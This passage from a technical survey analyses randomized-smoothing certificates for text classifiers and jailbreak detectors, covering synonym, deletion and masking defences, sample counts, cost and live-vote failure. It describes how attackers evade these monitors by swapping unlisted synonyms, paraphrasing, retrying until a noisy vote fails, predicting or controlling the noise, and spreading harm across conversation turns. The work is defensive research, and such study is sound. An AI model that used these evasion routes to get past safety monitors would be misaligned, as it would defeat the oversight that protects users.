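Suppose two words in a film review have $q_w = 0.95$ and all the others have $q_w = 1$. Even if the attacker swaps every word, no label's probability can change by more than 0.0975, so the leading label is safe if its margin exceeds 0.195.

The overlap can be 1 because of how Ye and colleagues build the sets. They link each word to its synonyms, then to the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If the resulting cluster has at most 100 words, every word in it gets the same set, and the noise completely hides which of them the attacker wrote. SAFER avoids the mistake in CluCERT's proof by measuring the overlap.

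The results are much stronger than for arbitrary replacements. An ordinary version of BERT, an early language model, was 91% accurate on IMDB film reviews, but one attack reduced this to 20.1%. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. With a smaller network, certified accuracy rose from 65.58% for sets of 20 words to 81.16% for sets of 100, then fell to 65.13% for sets of 1,000, because very large sets destroy too much of the review's meaning.

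Zeng and colleagues object that defenders cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. Attackers may have a larger synonym table, ask a language model for replacements that fit the context, or misspell words. A listed synonym can also change the meaning in context. For example, the table may list "pointed" as a synonym for "sharp", but replacing "sharp" with "pointed" in "a sharp increase" changes the meaning.

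RanMASK, the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym table but covers far fewer changes. They report certifying more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of short news items, against changes to any five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against changes to any two.

### Insertions and deletions

All of these certificates compare the original and the attacked text position by position. If an attacker inserts a word near the beginning, every later word shifts by one place, so nearly every position counts as changed.

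Random deletion avoids this problem, and it can cover insertions, deletions and replacements without any other noise. The defender deletes each token with probability $p$ and closes the gaps. If the attacker inserts one word, the noise deletes it with probability $p$, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original. The detector's score is therefore at least $p \cdot p_A$. If the attacker removes a word, the overlap comes from the copies of the original in which the noise deleted the same word. If the attacker replaces a word, the overlap comes from the copies in which the noise deleted the word at that place from both texts.

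Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, proved this by comparing the two texts through the longest sequence of tokens that they share in the same order. With two labels, the majority survives any $r$ edits if

$$p_A - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac12.$$

This condition is the same as for masking, but it covers more kinds of change. With $p = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.95$, masking certifies against five replaced tokens, and deletion certifies against five edits of any kind. RS-Del, which detects malware, correctly classified 91% of its test files and certified them against edits to any 128 bytes.

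In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the method to text classification with more than two labels. They trained a classifier on texts with most of the words deleted and certified each prediction with 95% confidence.

| Task | Average length in words | Share deleted | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
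| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam email | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews and spam emails have almost the same average length, but the spam certificates are three times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on film reviews because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive. Signs of spam tend to appear throughout a message. Six edits is the largest radius that a 90% deletion rate allows, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes, so a higher deletion rate might certify more edits.

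Huang and colleagues also re-ran RanMASK on AG News and found a median radius of two words, compared with the five that Zeng and colleagues report. Huang and colleagues' method withstood attacks better than RanMASK in 38 of 50 tests, although results were mixed for attacks that insert or delete words.

The certified sets are enormous but leave out most rewordings. The median certificate on SatNews covers at least $10^{54}$ texts, nearly all of them ungrammatical variants of one article. If an editor rewrote nine words of a 385-word article without changing its meaning, the result would fall outside the set.

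### Combining token counts with distance

Counting changed tokens also doesn't measure how different each new token is from the one it replaces. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 ICML paper, addresses this with a defence that keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far the changes move the embeddings.

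A simplified calculation for one changed token shows the benefit. Suppose the token stays visible with probability $v$, the Gaussian noise has strength $\sigma$, and the change moves the embedding by a distance $\delta$. The answer probabilities can then change by at most

$$v\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $\delta = \sigma$, the limit is 0.19, so the majority answer stays the same if $p_A$ is above 0.69. Hiding half of the tokens without adding Gaussian noise gives a limit of 0.5, which is too large to certify any majority vote. With $\delta = 6\sigma$, the limit is almost 0.5 even with the noise, so the method helps only against small movements.

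The defence also adds dummy tokens to the end of the prompt, so an attacker's suffix counts as replacing them and the prompt keeps a fixed length. A suffix certificate has to cover every suffix length up to its limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every prompt. It removes any two-token suffix exactly, but it can fail against a one-token suffix because it also deletes the last token of the request.

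The added assumption is that distance between embeddings reflects difference in meaning. This is doubtful, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. Ye and colleagues had to adjust their word vectors to keep opposites apart. If a model's embeddings for "3" and "5" are close, swapping them counts as a small change under the certificate, even though it changes the answer to the duck problem. The defender also needs access to the model's internals to add the noise.

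*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines text and image noise to certify models against simultaneous changes to a written request and a picture. Earlier certificates for such models commonly assumed that the attacker would not change the request, and this method removes that assumption. The text part of the certificate still measures changes by the number of tokens altered.

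### Attempts to certify meaning directly

Voting over paraphrases seems a natural defence against paraphrase attacks. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues rewrite each prompt in several ways meant to preserve its meaning, then combine the model's responses. They support this defence with experiments but don't prove a robustness guarantee.

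Paraphrasing lacks a proof because nobody knows how much the rewritten versions of two equivalent prompts overlap. The defender can calculate this overlap from $\beta$ for masking, but for paraphrasing it depends on how another language model rewrites the attacker's wording. If the distributions of rewrites for every pair of equivalent prompts were within a total variation distance $t$ of each other, a vote margin above $2t$ would survive every paraphrase. But an attacker can search for a wording that the model rewrites differently, and no one has proved a useful limit on $t$.

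*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a more direct approach, which requires two finite lists of edits to a text. One contains edits that preserve its meaning, such as synonym replacements and harmless typing errors. The other contains edits that change its meaning, such as negations and altered quantities. If $E$ is the function that turns a text into an embedding, the certificate calculates

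$$\Delta^2 = \min_{x' \in \text{changing}} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in \text{preserving}} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2.$$

A positive result proves that every listed edit that changes the meaning moves the embedding further than any listed edit that preserves the meaning. For example, if the smallest squared movement on the "changing" list is 0.5 and the largest on the "preserving" list is 0.2, the gap is 0.3. This tests for the right property, but it covers only the listed edits, and an attacker can use others. It also certifies the embedding, not a language model's answer.

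*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests whether guard models, which rate how safe a response is, give the same rating after another language model paraphrases the response. The results can reveal inconsistencies and help to train better guards, but they cannot rule out that an untested paraphrase would change the rating.

Conversations are even harder, because each message can look harmless on its own. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm across messages. Its guarantee of rapid detection holds only if harmful messages look more suspicious than ordinary ones, and the monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

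### What certificates cover for each kind of change

| Change the attacker makes | Does a certificate exist? | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced tokens | Yes, typically for one or two tokens in a short request | The prompt keeps its length and its correct answer | A single token decides the answer |
| Synonym swaps | Yes, even if every word changes | The attacker uses the defender's synonym table | Unlisted synonyms, misspellings, words whose meaning depends on context |
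| Insertions and deletions | Yes, with medians of two to eight words for text classifiers | The edits are few and keep the correct label | One word such as "not" is decisive, or the attacker rewrites more of the text |
| Appended text | Yes, with erase-and-check, up to a chosen length | The filter recognises the original request | The attacker also rewrites the request |
| Corrupted documents | Yes, with isolated votes | The attacker controls too few documents to overcome the vote margin | The answer requires several documents together |
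| Paraphrase | Only for an embedding, over a finite list of edits | The list includes what the attacker will write | Any other wording |
| Multi-turn conversation | Only a conditional guarantee of early detection | Harmful messages look more suspicious than ordinary ones | The harm is spread over messages that look harmless |

Even the certificates for appended text can cover too much: erase-and-check would still reject a request that a suffix had made harmless.

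### A measure of meaning

The dispute would end if someone found a measure of meaning that a computer could calculate and attackers could not exploit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect model. Under a perfect measure, every duck problem would be closer to all problems with the same answer than to any problem with a different answer. Anyone could then solve a new problem without a model, by keeping one example for each possible answer and finding the closest.

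A certificate can be useful even if its perturbation set leaves out many harmless rewordings, provided that every text in the set keeps the same correct answer. Several annotators could already test this condition by labeling texts from a certified set, including some that an attacker has chosen to fool the measure. A single text with a different correct answer would show that the set is too large. The certificate also requires a proof of how far the model's answer probabilities can move within the set, either by adding noise with a known overlap or by bounding the model's sensitivity.

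Narrow tasks are the most promising start. For arithmetic, a program could translate each problem into an equation and treat two problems as equivalent if their equations match. Both versions of the duck problem would become $2 \times (16 - 3 - 4)$, while replacing the 3 with a 5 would give a different equation. But translating the words into an equation is most of the work of solving the problem, and an attacker can target the translation too.

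## How many samples a guarantee needs and how it holds up under repeated attempts

Even a certificate that covers the right changes requires many runs of the model. The defender has to run the model on enough noisy copies to estimate $p_A$, and the deployed system then has to run it on fresh noisy copies of every live request. The number of copies depends mainly on how close the guaranteed score is to the threshold for flagging a request.

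### An exact bound for counted votes

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when nearly all the votes agree. Certification experiments usually use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. If the detector flags $n_A$ of $n$ noisy copies, the lower bound is the value $p_L$ that solves

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, p_L) \ge n_A] = \alpha.$$

If a detector's true probability of flagging a copy were below $p_L$, it would flag $n_A$ or more copies with probability less than $\alpha$. When it flags 90 of 100 copies, the 95% lower bound $p_L$ is 0.836, compared with 0.778 from Hoeffding's inequality. When it flags all 100, the bounds are 0.970 and 0.878.

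The unanimous case has a simple formula. If each run fails with probability $q$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the upper bound

$$q = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, zero failures in $n$ trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of about $3/n$, because $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$. At 99% confidence the bound is about $4.6/n$. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one copy in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a miss.

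The number of changed tokens that can be certified on AdvBench depends heavily on the choice of confidence bound. With a tenth of the tokens masked, certifying robustness to four changed tokens requires a miss rate of at most 5.4 in 100,000. If the detector flags all of a million masked copies, the 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.46 in 100,000, which is low enough. The Hoeffding bound is 152 in 100,000, which is low enough to certify only two changed tokens.

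### What the AdvBench certificates depend on

At the threshold of 4.6 in 100,000, about one harmful-looking copy in 22,000 is enough to flag a request. Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radii for other thresholds and sample counts from the flagging rates they had already observed. The results cover 50 requests and three detectors, based on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o.

| Threshold | Copies per request | Masking | Replacement |
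|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1,000,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.000046 | 100,000 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.000046 | 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The certificates in the masking column are also unevenly spread. After $d$ changed tokens, the highest score masking can guarantee is $0.1^d$, so a threshold of 0.0001 rules out a radius of four, 0.001 rules out three and 0.01 rules out two. Each step up in threshold lowers the average radius by about a quarter of a token. About a quarter of the request–detector pairs must therefore have had the maximum radius of four, while most of the others had a radius of one and about a tenth had none.

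Cutting the samples to 10,000 also rules out a radius of four tokens, because the upper bound on the miss rate is 46 in 100,000 even if the detector misses none. With 100,000 samples, a radius of four is possible only if the detector misses none. A single miss raises the bound to 6.6 in 100,000 and reduces the radius to three. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 100,000 would have no misses only 37% of the time. With a million samples, it could miss about 37 and still reach a radius of four. The recalculation drew no new samples, so it does not show how much the radius would vary between experiments.

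The zeros in the last row come from the light masking, so a defender who wants a higher threshold must mask more of the request.

### Confidence for one prompt and for fifty

Chen and colleagues claim 99% confidence only for each AdvBench certificate separately. If each of the 50 certificates has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that all of them are correct is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

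A defender who wants 99% confidence in the whole set of requests can divide the 1% error equally, leaving 0.02% for each one. By the union bound, the chance that any bound is false is then at most 1%. This less than doubles the smallest number of copies that can certify four changed tokens, from about 85,000 to 158,000.

An operator needs this correction before telling a customer that every request on a list is protected. It matters less for an average radius, because one false certificate among 50 can change the average by at most 0.08 tokens when no radius exceeds four tokens.

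### False alarms on harmless requests

The low threshold makes certificates possible by making the detector very easy to trigger. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 noisy copies of a harmless request. The request's score is then 22 times the threshold, so the ideal smoothed detector would always block it. Noise makes such mistakes more likely, since a repair model may fill a gap in an innocent question with an alarming word.

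Chen and colleagues tried to limit false alarms by telling the detector to classify unclear requests as safe. They also rejected Llama-3 Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, because it gave more false alarms than the detector did with their instructions. The threshold is the $4.6/n$ bound for 100,000 unflagged copies of an ordinary question from MTBench, a chatbot test.

Chen and colleagues caution that they used the MTBench questions to help choose the threshold, so the result is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate on other requests. An independent estimate would require new harmless requests, and the $3/n$ rule applies to these too. If the detector blocked none of 300 randomly chosen harmless requests, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that it blocks fewer than 1% of such requests. With 100,000 copies of each request, this test would take 30 million runs.

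### The price of reasoning

Chen and colleagues' detectors output only one word per answer, yet computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 graphics processors. A reasoning detector might generate 3,000 tokens before each answer, which would require more computation.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the product page for the company's cheapest current model, gives a price of 0.50 dollars per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 40 dollars for a much more capable model. At those prices, and ignoring the small cost of reading a short request, 3,000-token traces would cost:

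| Noisy copies of one request | Haiku 5.5, in dollars | Fable 5.2, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 120,000 |

Repeating the million-copy experiment on 50 requests would therefore cost $75,000 with Haiku and $6 million with Fable. Anthropic offers up to 50% off Haiku for batch processing, which suits certification because no user is waiting for the result. At Haiku's rates, a million runs of a model that read 200 tokens and answered in one word would cost only about $20.

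The cost of a run varies greatly with reasoning effort. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, which used about 67,600 output tokens. A million runs would cost roughly 900 dollars at the lowest setting and 34,000 dollars at the highest, so a defender would want the shortest trace that keeps $p_A$ high.

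A majority threshold needs far fewer copies. If the detector masks 80% of the tokens and flags all 30 noisy copies, the 95% lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.905, enough to certify two changed tokens. With Haiku, those traces would cost 4.5 cents. For smoothed images, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual suffice with little loss. Heavy masking is still the obstacle for text.

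### From the ideal function to a live vote

A deployed system can only estimate the smoothed average from $N$ noisy copies, so its vote can be wrong even when the certificate is right. Cohen and colleagues say the method's one major drawback is that this average cannot be computed exactly.

Consider the earlier masking example, in which the certificate guarantees a score of 0.54 after five changed tokens. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the vote fails to favour "harmful" is at most

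$$e^{-2N(0.54-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.0032N}.$$

This is 0.73 for 100 copies, 0.04 for 1,000 and about $10^{-14}$ for 10,000. Counting ties as failures, the exact probabilities are 0.24 for 100 copies and 0.006 for 1,000. At 100 copies, an attack inside the certified radius could therefore succeed about a quarter of the time.

The last changed tokens within the radius require the most additional copies to cover. In the same example, the guaranteed score after one changed token is 0.85. To keep the chance of a wrong vote below one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires 57 copies against one change and about 4,300 against five. A stopping rule that ends sampling once the vote is clear could lower the average number of copies for ordinary requests.

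The $10^{-14}$ figure also assumes that the score is at least 0.54. If the certificate holds with 99% confidence, its bound on $p_A$ may have up to a 1% chance of being false. Adding more copies to the live vote cannot correct a false bound, so the certificate's error rate soon becomes the larger risk.

Chen and colleagues' low threshold requires a different rule in deployment, because only a few copies of an attacked request may look harmful. The simplest rule blocks a request if the detector flags any copy. The table assumes that a tenth of the tokens are masked and that the detector never misses the harmful request before it is attacked. The last column also assumes that the detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless request.

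| Changed tokens | Guaranteed score | Copies for a 99% chance of blocking the attack | Chance of blocking the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 459 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 4,603 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 46,050 | 37% |

Each additional changed token that the guarantee covers multiplies the number of copies by ten. With 3,000-token traces from Haiku, protection against one changed token would cost about 7 cents per request, and protection against four would cost 69 dollars.

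### Attackers who try again

An attacker can submit the same prompt repeatedly and wait for an unlucky draw of the noise. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one success in $M$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^M \le M\varepsilon.$$

At a score of 0.54, a vote over 100 copies fails 24% of the time, so ten attempts have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 copies, 100 attempts have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. With 10,000 copies, even a million attempts have only about a one in 100 million chance of succeeding at least once.

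Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, use the term "Nag Factor" for the weakness of randomized defenses to repeated attempts. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even when each vote used 100 copies.

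The defender can plan for retries at a modest cost. To keep the total risk over $M$ attempts below $\delta$ when the guaranteed score is $p$, it is enough to use

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

For $p = 0.54$ and a total risk of 1%, each vote requires about 1,440 copies to withstand one attempt and about 5,760 to withstand a million. These numbers hold even if the attacker changes the prompt after each failure, as long as every prompt stays inside the certified set and every vote uses fresh noise.

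### Why the noise must be fresh and unpredictable

To counter repeated attempts, Lucas and colleagues instead recommend using the same noise for every prediction. The same image then always gets the same label, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker. Under a standard white-box attack on images, the fixed-noise and random-noise versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. This suggests that the measured protection came from averaging over copies rather than from unpredictable noise.

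The usual calculation for a live vote assumes that the attacker chooses the prompt without knowing the noise. Suppose a defender takes three copies of a 100-token prompt and randomly masks 90% of the tokens in each. Each token has a 2.8% chance of being visible in at least two copies, so an attacker who has to guess will rarely change a token that could affect a majority of the votes. An attacker who knows the masks can choose such a token whenever one exists, which happens 94% of the time.

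A guarantee can still be proved with fixed noise if the defender uses enough copies to cover every allowed prompt at once. For a 20-token request and a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about $5 \times 10^{27}$ ways to change five tokens. Setting $M$ to this number gives about 21,000 copies for a score of 0.54 and a total risk of 1%. The model's own sampling must also use fixed seeds. This guarantee covers all allowed variants of one original request, provided that the original was chosen independently of the noise. If an attacker can choose the original after learning the noise, the defender needs more copies.

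Fresh noise avoids this overhead only if the attacker cannot predict it. Anyone who learns the software's seed can reproduce the masks. A cryptographic random number generator makes prediction much harder. The defender should also keep each draw secret until the system has received the prompt.

The noise must also have the distribution that the proof assumes. Suppose the certificate assumes that the software masks 90% of tokens, but it actually masks 88%, and the detector flags 95% of the copies. Using 90%, the formula gives a guaranteed score of 0.54 after five changes, but the correct figure is 0.48, which is no longer a majority.

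Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who controls the source of randomness can exploit this dependence. Their attacks on Gaussian smoothing made the certified robustness too high or too low by a factor of up to 81. A set of tests that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for random number generators did not detect the manipulation at its default settings. Accidental errors can also break a proof. They cite Mironov's 2012 discovery that rounding caused textbook software for another kind of noise, used to protect personal data, to violate its privacy guarantee.

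### The cost at realistic thresholds

Deciding whether the cost is acceptable requires certified radii at thresholds and sample budgets that an operator could use. Chen and colleagues' recalculation cannot supply them, because it raised the threshold without increasing the masking. A fairer test would:

1. Set a limit on false alarms, such as 1% of harmless requests, and check it on requests that played no part in choosing the threshold.
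2. Try thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, choosing a suitable masking rate for each on separate requests.
3. Certify each request with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reasoning traces, and correct the confidence level for the number of requests.
4. Report the cost of a live decision for a stated number of attempts by an attacker.

Suppose a reasoning detector reaches a certified $p_A$ of 0.8 with 80% of the tokens masked. Changing one token lowers the guaranteed score to 0.6. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 attempts then takes 576 copies per request, which cost about 86 cents with Haiku and 69 dollars with Fable. An operator might pay 86 cents to screen an order for dangerous materials, but probably not to screen every message to a free chatbot.
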